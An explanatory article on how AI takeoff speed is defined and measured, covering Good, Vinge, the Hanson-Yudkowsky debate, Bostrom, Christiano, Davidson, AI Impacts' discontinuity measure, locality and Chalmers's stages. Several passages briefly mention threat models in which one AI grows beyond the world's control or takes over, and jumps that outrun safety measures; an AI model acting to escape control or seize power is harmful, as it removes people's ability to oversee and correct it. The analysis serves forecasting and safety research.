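# Definitions and Measures of AI Takeoff Speed

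## What "takeoff speed" refers to and the choices every definition makes

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence with limited influence on the world to AI that far exceeds human capability or transforms the world. Takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens, though there is no single agreed way to measure it. People who study the risks of advanced AI care about takeoff speed because governments would have time to react, and engineers would have time to test each new system, if the transition took decades, but almost none if it took days.

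Two people who expect the same future can disagree about whether to call it a fast or slow takeoff, because established usages conflict. For example, if an AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional (human-level AI, or AGI) is followed two years later by one vastly better than any human, the takeoff could be called hard, soft or moderate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the idea of a sudden "hard" takeoff, said in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) that his argument would still hold if the explosion lasted two years. The wiki entry *AI Takeoff* (2024) on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of the discussion, describes a "soft" takeoff as self-improvement over years or decades, and pairs soft with slow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has a middle category, "moderate", for takeoffs that last months or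 years.

### How the idea developed

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the underlying mechanism in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Most writers now use the term "superintelligence" instead, meaning AI much better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In the passage that later writers quote, he gives no figure for how long the explosion would last.

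*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) came closer to describing a speed. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, they will create still greater minds on a still shorter time scale. He expected the change to be faster than any previous technical revolution, and he wondered what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. He used the word "singularity" rather than "takeoff". The mathematician John von Neumann had already applied "singularity" to accelerating technological progress in general, but Vinge noted the difference and insisted that superhuman intellect was the essence of the singularity.

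The terms hard and soft takeoff reached a wide readership through a debate in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias between Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a wiki entry by Dai and Crowley, describes the debate as long-awaited. Yudkowsky's central idea was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own cognitive algorithms and the improved algorithms then do the next round of rewriting. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) compared this to reinvesting the returns from a bond. If an investor keeps a fixed sum in a bond and spends the returns, the total returns grow linearly, *y = mt*. If the investor buys more bonds with the returns, growth at each moment depends on what has already accumulated, *dy/dt = my*, and the result is compound interest,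 *y = e^(mt)*.

A quantity that grows exponentially, as savings do with compound interest, has a constant doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and first doubles after four years. If it grows exponentially, it reaches 4 after eight years. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, it reaches 4 after six years, 8 after seven and 16 after seven and a half. This curve follows the equation *dy/dt = y²/8* and goes to infinity at year eight. No physical quantity does that, because some limit on energy, materials or chips would stop the growth first. Both curves are at 2 in year four, which is one reason people can look at the same early data and expect very different outcomes.

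Yudkowsky did not claim literal infinity either. He thought that a self-improving AI would either peter out, because its improvements stopped yielding further ones, or "go FOOM", his informal term for an extremely rapid rise. He thought a soft takeoff would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. Hanson found the mathematics unpersuasive. He replied that in real economies dozens of factors speed each other up while others slow them down, and the result is usually exponential growth with rare jumps to a faster rate. A reader of the essay correctly raised a simpler difficulty, which is that the constant *m* in *dy/dt = my* can have any value. An exponential process may double every day or every century, so the equation alone does not distinguish fast growth from slow.

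The most familiar scale comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one lasts minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano instead uses world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

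By 2020 the term had so many uses that Matthew Barnett compiled a list of about a dozen. When he asked people who argued for "slow" or "fast" takeoff to be specific, they often meant something quite different from what he had supposed. Besides the definitions above, his list includes continuous takeoff, in which AI develops roughly as past progress would suggest; Tobias Baumann's proposal to track the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems carry out; and "no takeoff", Barnett's label for the belief that economic growth will never become very fast, which is compatible with superintelligence arriving.

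Barnett also corrected a common reading of Hanson. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents Hanson as expecting a gradual change, comparable to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Barnett pointed out that Hanson had argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double within months. The two descriptions are compatible because Hanson accepted that growth could be very fast but doubted that a single project would outgrow everyone else.

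### Five choices

To operationalize a vague idea is to restate it as something people can settle by observation. An operationalization of takeoff speed has to specify a quantity to measure, a start point, an end point, a way to measure time, and a scope, such as one AI system, one company or the world.

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky were already discussing takeoff in terms of different quantities. Hanson described Yudkowsky's scenario as growth of over twenty orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in roughly a week. Yudkowsky replied that this did not sound right and turned to cognitive work, which he thought could speed up at least a thousandfold from the removal of human failings alone. Hanson then explained that he had meant total capacity to do things, "something like economic product". *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a later forum post, divides the economy into a part driven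 by AI and a part driven by everything else. The AI part accelerates, but it starts out so small that total output hardly changes until AI is close to transforming everything. The same period is then a slow takeoff when measured by technological progress and a fast one when measured by GDP.

Some forecasters prefer to track what goes into AI, such as effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. For example, a company that acquires four times as many chips, and finds algorithms that need half as much computation for the same result, has eight times the effective compute. An AI's ability does not necessarily rise in proportion to its inputs. *Hard Takeoff* considers an AI that improves only ten times as fast when given ten thousand times the computing power.

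Definitions differ on when takeoff starts. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion to begin once an AI was good enough to do AI theory, and he allowed "some number of years" of earlier work to bring it there. One of his readers objected that people had been using artificial intelligence for over fifty years, and asked what he was waiting for before he started the clock. Bostrom starts at roughly human level. Tom Davidson, who built a detailed model of takeoff, starts much earlier. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also on Astral Codex Ten, reports his estimate of about three years from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year. People had called this kind of scenario a slow takeoff, but Davidson considers the name a mistake because progress can pass through every intermediate stage and still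 be very quick.

The end point varies just as much. Davidson's three years end when AI can do every job. Bostrom's interval ends only when a machine greatly exceeds the combined intellect of contemporary humanity. Vinge had earlier distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from a superhuman mind of a better kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of living with a dog's mind, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Takeoff will be shorter if it is defined as ending with the fast human-like mind rather than the better kind. Baumann tries to avoid such thresholds, arguing that AI is likely to pass people in some fields long before others.

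Most definitions measure takeoff in calendar time. Yudkowsky at one point counted sequential machine steps instead. A two-gigahertz processor runs through about 10^15 steps in a week and about 10^19 in a century, so everything people call fast or slow falls within a factor of about ten thousand. Baumann allows for economic time, which adjusts for the rate of economic growth, and political time, which adjusts for the rate of social change. In political time, a year in which institutions change as much as they once did in ten years would count as ten years. Others have proposed measuring takeoff by how much of the work needed to make AI systems safe can be finished during it, which is closer to what many of them care about but much harder to observe.

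Definitions of takeoff speed differ in scope, meaning whose progress they count. Hanson opened his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky by imagining a company, UberTool, that keeps its improvements to itself, uses its tools to build better tools, and emerges only when it can undercut most industries. Takeoff would begin on the day the company emerged if measured by world output, but some time earlier if measured by progress inside UberTool. Scope was also the subject when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The motion was whether the first movers would soon dominate a larger part of the world than those of the farming and industrial revolutions had.

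The table compares the main definitions on the five choices. The last row describes the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than it would without it. This measure has become common as AI systems have taken on research work.

| Definition | Quantity | Start point | End point | Clock | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, hard takeoff | Capability of a self-improving AI | AI can strongly improve itself | Capability beyond the rest of the world's control | Calendar time | One system |
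| Bostrom | Machine intelligence | Roughly human level | Far above humanity's combined intellect | Calendar time | One system |
| Christiano | World output | A four-year doubling | The first one-year doubling | Calendar time | World |
| Davidson | Share of jobs AI can do, by economic value | 20% | 100% | Calendar time | World economy |
| Baumann | Share of economic activity due to autonomous AI | Low share, no fixed figure | High share, no fixed figure | Calendar, economic or political time | World |
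| Continuous takeoff | AI progress compared with its earlier trend | Not fixed | Powerful AI | Years of past progress | Not fixed |
| Progress multiplier | Pace of AI research relative to its pace without AI | A chosen multiple | A higher multiple | Calendar time | One company or the whole field |

### Takeoff speed and timelines

Forecasters use "timelines" to mean how soon takeoff will begin, which is a separate question from how fast it will go. Vinge gave a timeline when he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His remark about a month or a day, in the same paper, concerns speed. Any timeline can go with any takeoff speed. A person may expect human-level AI in fifty years and superintelligence a week later, or human-level AI very soon and superintelligence long after that. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest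 path to AGI* sets out the case that the second combination might be the safest.

The boundary between the timeline and the takeoff depends on the start point. If takeoff begins when an AI can do AI theory, the years leading up to that moment belong to the timeline. If it begins when AI can do a fifth of the world's jobs, some of those years probably belong to the takeoff. Two forecasters who expect the same events in every year could therefore report different timelines and different takeoff speeds.

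Takeoff speed and arrival date are separate concepts, but a forecast of one can constrain a forecast of the other. Suppose a forecaster expects world output to double within the single year 2030 and also expects a slow takeoff by Christiano's criterion, which requires a complete four-year doubling to finish before the one-year doubling starts. The four-year doubling must then have begun by the start of 2026. If the forecaster sees no sign of such growth, they have to give up either the early date or the slow takeoff.

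## Continuity, speed and locality as separate properties

People who say "slow takeoff" or "fast takeoff" usually mean several things at once. According to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, researchers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy expect the rise of AI to be gradual, shared among many actors and potentially survivable, while those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect it to be sudden, concentrated in one system and catastrophic. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen objects that it is easy to add further unstated assumptions, for instance that in a slow takeoff people have recognized the danger, or that AI is much easier to make safe.

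Continuity is how closely AI progress keeps to its earlier trend. Speed is how long the takeoff lasts in calendar time. Locality is how far one project outgrows everyone else. None of the three implies another, although some combinations are much easier to imagine than others.

### Continuity

The usual measure of continuity comes from Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what extrapolating past progress would have predicted. The size of a discontinuity is the number of years of progress at the past rate that would have produced the same improvement.

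AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the best machine of some kind scored 600 five years ago, scores had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now scores 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it is worth ten to a hundred years of progress and large if it is worth more. A jump is "robust" if a researcher judges that it clearly departs from a well-established trend.

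The measure compares a jump with the field's usual pace, so the same improvement can be a large jump in one field and an ordinary step in another. If scores had been rising by 20 units a year, the same 200 units would be ten years of progress in five, a discontinuity of only five years. This makes the thresholds very hard to reach for a technology that improves as quickly as AI. If a capability doubles every year, a new system has to be about a thousand times better than the trend predicts to be ten years ahead. A system a hundred times better than predicted would be less than seven years ahead and would not count, though the people responsible for controlling it would probably call it a jump.

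Continuity in this sense differs from continuity in mathematics, where a curve is continuous if it has no gaps. A score that climbs from 10 to 1,000 in one afternoon, passing through every value in between, is mathematically continuous. But if scores had previously risen by one unit a year, the climb is a discontinuity of about 990 years on Grace's measure. Some people therefore prefer to talk about "gradual" or "incremental" progress. Conversely, if nothing improves for a century and the whole century's expected progress then arrives in a day, AI Impacts counts no discontinuity, because the new machine is exactly where the trend would have put it.

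Deciding which trend to extrapolate is harder. World output over the last 10,000 years roughly fits a hyperbola, a curve whose growth rate keeps rising. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the Industrial Revolution is continuous if it belongs to that curve, but discontinuous on the scale of millennia, where it "exploded out of nowhere". The post calls such trends "continuous, but fast". Someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have badly underestimated nineteenth-century growth, but would have been much less surprised by it if they had already identified the hyperbola.

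The accelerating curve from the previous section shows how much the choice can matter. It starts at 1, reaches 2 after four years, and would reach 32 after seven years and nine months. An observer who measures it only at those three points and assumes exponential growth would infer a doubling time of four years from the first two. At that rate, the four doublings from 2 to 32 should take 16 years. They take three years and nine months, so the observer finds a moderate discontinuity of just over twelve years. An observer who extrapolates the hyperbola finds no discontinuity. Measuring more often also shrinks the jump. If the first observer measures at every doubling and updates the growth rate each time, no reading is more than two years ahead of the trend.

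A real example of this is the SS *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s that weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, compared it with the record sizes of Royal Navy warships because she had no long series for ships in general. The *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in warship size. But a hyperbola fitted the warship data better, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. It could not have been much further ahead, because the hyperbola reached infinite ship size by the late 1860s.

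AI Impacts treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and it usually accepts a new, faster trend only after two surprising results in a row. These rules are reasonable for most technologies, but they make a hyperbolic trend look like a series of jumps. People who expect AI progress to accelerate can therefore use Grace's measure correctly and still disagree about whether the takeoff was continuous.

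### Speed without a jump, and jumps without speed

Alexander compares a continuous but quick takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though any two points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height. He adds that a gradual takeoff is in one sense faster. If AI starts helping with research early, it is more capable at every date before it reaches human level than it would be if progress stayed flat until somebody found a single crucial insight.

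*Continuous doesn't mean slow*, an essay on Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper's blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that once a lab has AI that can fully replace its human employees, it can multiply its workforce 100,000-fold by running copies of that AI. If the copies do AI research, they could develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

A 100,000-fold increase in a workforce need not be a jump. AI Impacts considered a similar argument, that copying AI would create a jump, and thought it was confused. A company that writes a better audio player can put it on millions of computers at once, but those computers already had a slightly worse one. Likewise, a lab that can run a huge number of human-level researchers could probably have run a similar number of slightly worse ones not long before. Copying would enlarge a jump that had some other cause, but AI Impacts could not see how it would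 create one. Similarly, when better AI speeds up AI research, each step is only a little faster than the last, so an intelligence explosion is not strictly a discontinuity, although AI Impacts accepts that it could look much like one to the people living through it.

Progress can also be slow after a jump. According to Grace, the tallest structures took seven thousand years to go from five metres to thirteen. The Pyramid of Djoser then reached 62.5 metres, and within about a century the Egyptians had built one of 146.5 metres. Nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. An AI takeoff might resemble this if a lab suddenly produced human-level AI that fell short of superintelligence, and researchers then spent decades failing to improve on it.

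Jumps and faster growth tend to go together. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends, most chosen because they seemed likely to contain jumps. Grace noticed a sharp change in the growth rate in 15 of them, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Land speed records are a counterexample. Progress went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year around the time of the first jet-propelled car, but no record was more than ten years ahead of the average pace of all earlier records.

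The distinction matters for safety because sudden jumps cause problems beyond the shortage of time that quick progress brings. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that a jump could take AI past existing safety measures all at once. Many AI safety plans use each generation of systems to help control the next, which is more likely to work if the next generation is only slightly better, even if it arrives soon. *takes on takeoff*, another forum post, adds that safety research done before a jump might not apply afterwards, and that its earlier success could give people a false sense of security.

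### Locality

In 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about locality. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to outgrow the rest of the world, while Hanson expected many actors to share the growth. Hanson had in mind whole brain emulation, in which computers run detailed copies of human brains, and he regarded AI as an input to the economy, somewhat like electricity, rather than as an invention that arrives on a particular day. People called his view "slow" because he expected the growth to be shared, even though he thought output could double within months.

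One precise test of locality is whether a single project comes to have more AI capability than everyone else combined. This depends on the difference between the project's growth rate and everyone else's. Suppose the leading project starts with 1% of the world's AI capability. If its capability doubles every month and everyone else's does too, its share stays at 1% however quickly the total grows. If everyone else's instead doubles once a year, the leader overtakes the rest of the world combined in a little over seven months.

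So the dispute is about what would keep the leader growing faster than everyone else. Martin and Eth (2021), in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, list relevant considerations, several of them from Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. A lead is more likely to grow if the leader can keep its innovations secret, or can turn its profits into more hardware and the hardware into much better AI. High fixed costs would keep most competitors out from the start. A lead is more likely to shrink if imitation is easier than discovery, or if AI systems can easily trade code and knowledge with each other.

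Martin and Eth think that a faster takeoff makes concentration more likely, since AI development would probably speed up more than the institutions and competitors trying to keep up. They do not think this must happen, because even in an intelligence explosion every project could accelerate at the same rate, so that none could pull ahead.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, rejects the idea of a single self-improving system. He expects future AI to be modular, with many specialised systems doing individual tasks better than any one system could do them all. He also considers self-improvement a matter of degree, ranging from the whole world working to improve a system to a system improving only itself, with almost no outside help. Technology already helps people develop better technology, so the world as a whole has been improving itself for a long time.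 Alexander's illustration of AI taking over research fits this view. A coding assistant might do 1% of the work of creating the next AI, a later system 5% or 50%, and human-level AI could do all of it. Self-improvement doesn't suddenly begin at any of these percentages. The work could also pass from people to AI throughout an industry without any one system doing most of it.

### The eight combinations

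The table below combines the three properties. A takeoff is continuous here if AI capability does not jump well above its trend around human level. It is quick if world output, or the nearest equivalent, at some point doubles within a year, and local if one project gains more AI capability than everyone else combined. The table places Yudkowsky, Christiano, Hanson and the sceptic according to Martin and Eth's summary of their views.

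The first row uses an idea from *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of informal notes on the personal wiki Issawiki. The page raises the possibility that AI will progress steadily until it is a little below human level in general intelligence, and then a single system will cross some threshold and leave everyone behind. It also quotes Drexler's related point that any fast takeoff will probably happen in a world "already far up the slope of a slow takeoff trajectory". He found it extremely implausible that people would face high-level AI before anyone had weaker AI powerful enough to be strategically decisive.

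| Continuous | Quick | Local | View or scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Issawiki's soft-hard takeoff |
| Yes | Yes | No | Christiano; Hanson |
| Yes | No | Yes | Over many decades, one company reinvests its profits in hardware that rivals cannot afford |
| Yes | No | No | The sceptic: output takes years or longer to double, and many actors have comparable AI |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yudkowsky |
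| No | Yes | No | Somebody publishes a missing idea that turns existing systems everywhere into human-level AI |
| No | No | Yes | One lab makes a secret breakthrough, but its AI is expensive to run and very hard to improve |
| No | No | No | Somebody publishes the missing idea, but regulation and slow physical work hold back growth |

Four of the eight rows are hard to fill, and these contain invented scenarios. A continuous, slow and local takeoff gives competitors decades to catch up. If the leader starts with 1% of the world's AI capability and doubles it every ten years, while everyone else's doubles every twenty, the leader needs more than 130 years to overtake everyone else combined. It would have to keep its secrets, its staff and its legal right to operate throughout. A government could shorten the process by putting most of the world's research effort into one project, but the concentration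 would then result from a political decision.

A jump that many actors share is difficult for a different reason. Martin and Eth consider it highly likely that a jump would concentrate capabilities at first, because one project will presumably get there before the others. The scenarios in the table avoid this by assuming that somebody publishes the idea when everyone already has the hardware to use it. That is possible, but a company that made the discovery would have strong reasons not to publish it.

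In a slow, local takeoff that begins with a jump, the leader has to keep its advantage while making little further progress, which is difficult. The *Great Eastern* remained the largest ship for about forty years on many measures, but its cargo holds were apparently never full and there was little demand for anything bigger. Demand for human-level AI would be far greater, so competitors would have much more reason to copy it.

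The published views do not fit the table perfectly. Hanson expects world output to go from doubling every few decades to doubling every few months, which would be a discontinuity relative to the old exponential trend. Martin and Eth answer "no" for him because their question is about a jump in AI capabilities. The first row has a similar problem, since a threshold that sets off very rapid improvement could easily look like a jump to anyone who had not predicted the acceleration.

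### Predictability, similarity and self-improvement

Grace found a predictable jump in technological progress, although people often assume that continuous progress is predictable and that jumps are surprises. In 1957 the first intercontinental ballistic missile raised the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic to about 10,000 knots, roughly 500 years ahead of the trend. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The first missile with enough range was therefore certain to break the speed record by a huge margin. Anyone who had noticed that rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast the jump.

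Continuous progress can also surprise everyone if it follows a curve that people identify only afterwards. Some writers influenced by Vinge define the singularity as the point at which existing models of progress stop working. That definition concerns what forecasters know, and it could apply to a takeoff of any speed.

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger calls a takeoff homogeneous if the AI systems in it are much alike, especially in whether they are safe. Training a powerful model costs far more than running a copy, so many organisations might use copies or close variants of the same one. Control could then be spread over thousands of companies while a single flaw affected all of them. Conversely, one company could hold nearly all the world's AI capability in systems of very different designs. A takeoff's locality is therefore a poor guide to its homogeneity, as are its speed and continuity.

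Self-improvement is a possible cause of takeoff, though people often treat it as part of the definition. Martin and Eth keep it separate by splitting the debate into four questions: whether feedback from AI to AI research will produce an intelligence explosion, whether there will be a jump around human-level AI for some other reason, how quickly the economy will grow once human-level AI has matured, and whether many comparably powerful systems will exist.

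A jump could happen without self-improvement if the last step towards human-level AI acts like a missing gear in a machine. Whole brain emulation is a likely example, because an emulation that is 99% finished probably has far less than 99% of the abilities of a complete one. Spare computing power would make such a jump bigger, since the new system could use all of it immediately. But spare computing power does not cause a jump on its own, because developers might use it up gradually.

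A software-driven intelligence explosion instead requires that improvements not become steeply harder to find, that there be no limit to intelligence just above the human level, and that further progress depend mainly on intelligence rather than on physical processes that nobody can speed up. Martin and Eth also describe a hardware-driven explosion, in which AIs design better chips, the chips run more AIs, and the larger population designs still better chips. This could happen even if no individual AI became more capable on a fixed amount of hardware. Either kind of explosion could begin after a period of slower growth, with no jump at human level.

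Christiano and Hanson share a row in the table but differ on Martin and Eth's four questions. Martin and Eth read Christiano as expecting an intelligence explosion, in which growth keeps accelerating and passes through complete doublings of about a year. They read Hanson as expecting no explosion and a new, steady doubling time of weeks to months. Yudkowsky expects both an explosion and a separate jump, while the sceptic expects neither.

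Rapid progress does not require self-improvement either. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress could happen in a decade. They expect this even if AI does not speed up its own software development, computing power stops growing in the near term, and algorithms improve more slowly.

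## Time from human-level AI to superintelligence

The best-known definition of takeoff speed is the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. Nick Bostrom set it out in *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion* (2014), the fourth chapter of his book *Superintelligence*. He measures the interval in calendar time and tracks the world's most capable AI system, regardless of the rest of the economy.

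### Bostrom's end points and categories

Takeoff begins when a machine reaches "approximate parity" with a human baseline. The baseline is the intellectual ability of a representative adult who can use the information and tools available in a developed country. Takeoff ends when a machine attains "strong superintelligence", which Bostrom describes as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". He fixes both levels at roughly where they stood in 2014 because they would otherwise rise as people acquired better tools.

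The start point requires only that a machine match a representative adult, who cannot design a bridge or diagnose a rare disease. A machine could therefore reach that point some years before it counted as AGI.

Bostrom's categories correspond to what people would have time to do. In a slow takeoff, which lasts decades or centuries, governments could negotiate treaties and work out how to enforce them, universities could train new experts, and people losing out could organise campaigns. If one approach failed, people could try another. Bostrom thinks most preparations made before a slow takeoff would become obsolete, because better solutions would appear during the takeoff.

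A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People could not build new institutions or security systems in that time, but they could apply existing ones to the problem. Developments might stay secret, although a government watching for them could nationalise a project or shut it down. In a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days, the outcome depends almost entirely on preparations already in place. At the slow end of that range, somebody might still have time for a simple, planned action, which Bostrom compares to opening the nuclear suitcase.

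The length of the takeoff also affects how many projects go through it at once. The leading project will almost certainly finish before a rival starts if takeoff lasts a few days, but several projects could be going through it at the same time if it lasts decades.

The boundaries between the categories are less settled than their descriptions. A takeoff lasting weeks falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate categories, though he counts it as fast in his next chapter. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use nearly the same interval but call a takeoff fast if it takes days, weeks or months, and slow if it takes years or decades. They would therefore call a three-year takeoff slow, while Bostrom would call it moderate. Kokotajlo, in a page for AI Impacts, says that Bostrom's categories seem to match common usage, but that the criteria for whether a takeoff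 has occurred are generally ambiguous.

### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom analyses the speed of takeoff with a simple relation:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. It includes the developers' work, any useful work from the rest of the world, and whatever the system contributes to its own improvement. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the same engineers, working equally hard, make progress half as fast as last year, recalcitrance has doubled.

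There are no agreed units for intelligence or design effort, and Bostrom calls the relation merely qualitative. It is also true by definition, because recalcitrance is whatever number makes the two sides equal. Any forecast therefore requires further claims about how effort and recalcitrance will change around human level. Bostrom expects effort to grow, at first because a promising project attracts money and staff, and later because the system contributes to its own improvement, and he thinks recalcitrance may well fall.

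One of Bostrom's examples is a machine that understands text about as well as a ten-year-old but reads so fast that it could absorb the entire Library of Congress within a few weeks. In a comment under *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's notes on the chapter for an online reading group, a reader asks why such a machine would not have read most of the internet on its way to human level. Later practice supports this objection, since developers train large language models on huge amounts of internet text from the beginning.

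Bostrom also works through a numerical case. Suppose that people apply a constant amount of effort, *c*, and the system's capability, *I*, doubles every 18 months. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as capability rises. Setting recalcitrance equal to 1/*I* gives

*dI/dt = cI*

with a doubling time of (ln 2)/*c*, or 18 months. Now let the system work on itself and contribute effort equal to its capability. Total effort becomes *c + I*, so

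*dI/dt = (c + I)I*

Bostrom uses the word "crossover" for the point beyond which the system does most of the work of improving itself. At the crossover *I* equals *c*, so the system has doubled the total effort and capability is growing at twice its old rate. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, rather than the nine it would take at that rate, because the system keeps improving. The doublings after that take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. Just before month 18 the system is a thousand times as capable as at the crossover, and at month 18 capability in the equation goes to infinity.

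If recalcitrance stays constant and the system supplies all the effort, its capability grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to capability, growth is linear, because the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort.

The length of the takeoff also depends on where the crossover falls relative to human level. Suppose strong superintelligence means a thousand times the capability at the crossover. If the crossover occurs at human level, the takeoff lasts 18 months. If a human-level system is only an eighth as capable as one at the crossover, the same equation adds more than three years.

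*Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how far away a crossover can be. If Google's staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, making its search engine 10% faster would save 0.05% of their time, and the company would make its next improvements 1.0005 times as fast. To approach a crossover, Google would need products that did a large part of its employees' work. Grace doubted Bostrom's overall argument for a relatively fast takeoff. She thought its most controversial step was the claim that either the crossover is close to human level or growth is already explosive before it.

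### Chalmers's stages

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers divides a similar interval into stages. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that unless something prevents it, AI+ will come soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+.

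Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. His argument is therefore compatible with a slow, moderate or fast takeoff in Bostrom's sense. In *When Is "Soon"?*, a reply on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson contrasts Chalmers's talk of superintelligence "within centuries" with Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which a machine in a basement might grow powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world. Chalmers deliberately chooses loose time spans so that his claim, that superintelligence will follow human-level AI, is a conservative one.

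The stages are useful even without dates because they distinguish scenarios that Bostrom's single interval does not. Two forecasts could both put ten years between AI and AI++, with AI+ arriving after nine years in one and after one year in the other. Only in the second would people spend most of the decade alongside machines cleverer than any human.

Chalmers and Bostrom also disagree about whether speed alone can make an AI superintelligent. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion", in which human-level AIs design faster processors. Each doubling of their speed takes them two years of their own working time, so successive doublings take two calendar years, then one year, then six months. Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, so an AI that only gets faster never becomes AI+. Bostrom counts thinking vastly faster than people as one form of superintelligence.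 They could therefore disagree about whether the same AI had completed a takeoff or hardly begun one.

### Where the clock starts

Both definitions need a single scale on which a system can be above or below a person. Chalmers acknowledges this and assumes such a scale for simplicity. Real systems have uneven abilities, so it is unclear when one has reached human level.

Suppose a model released in 2026 is far better than any professional at mathematics, slightly better at software, and worse at everything else. The table divides all cognitive work into four kinds and shows an invented score for the model on each, with 100 for a human professional. Every score rises by ten points a year.

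| Kind of work | Share of wages | Score in 2026 | When AI matches a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2% | 220 | Before 2026 |
| Software | 8% | 120 | Before 2026 |
| Office work | 50% | 60 | 2030 |
| Running long projects | 40% | 20 | 2034 |

The average score in 2026 is 105, so by that measure the takeoff has already begun. The wage-weighted average is only 52 and does not pass 100 until 2031. The weakest score reaches 100 in 2034. If strong superintelligence arrives in 2036, the takeoff lasts at least ten years by the first measure, about five by the second and two by the third, even if everyone agrees about what AI can do in each year.

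A plain average lets a surplus in mathematics make up for a deficit elsewhere, even though mathematical skill can't replace the skills needed to run a construction project. The average also depends on how finely the list divides the work, so giving algebra and geometry separate rows would raise it. Still, a plain average seems closest to what Bostrom had in mind, because he describes his machine that reads like a very fast ten-year-old as perhaps roughly human-equivalent on balance.

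Weighting tasks by wages is less arbitrary. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020. He fixes the year because the weights would otherwise change as new tasks appear and as automated tasks, which tend to lose their share of GDP, count for less. The weights matter less at the top of the scale, because if scores above 100 count only as 100, a weighted average reaches 100 only when every score does. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can match professionals at about 100% of cognitive tasks, so in practice it arrives when AI has caught up on nearly all of its weakest tasks.

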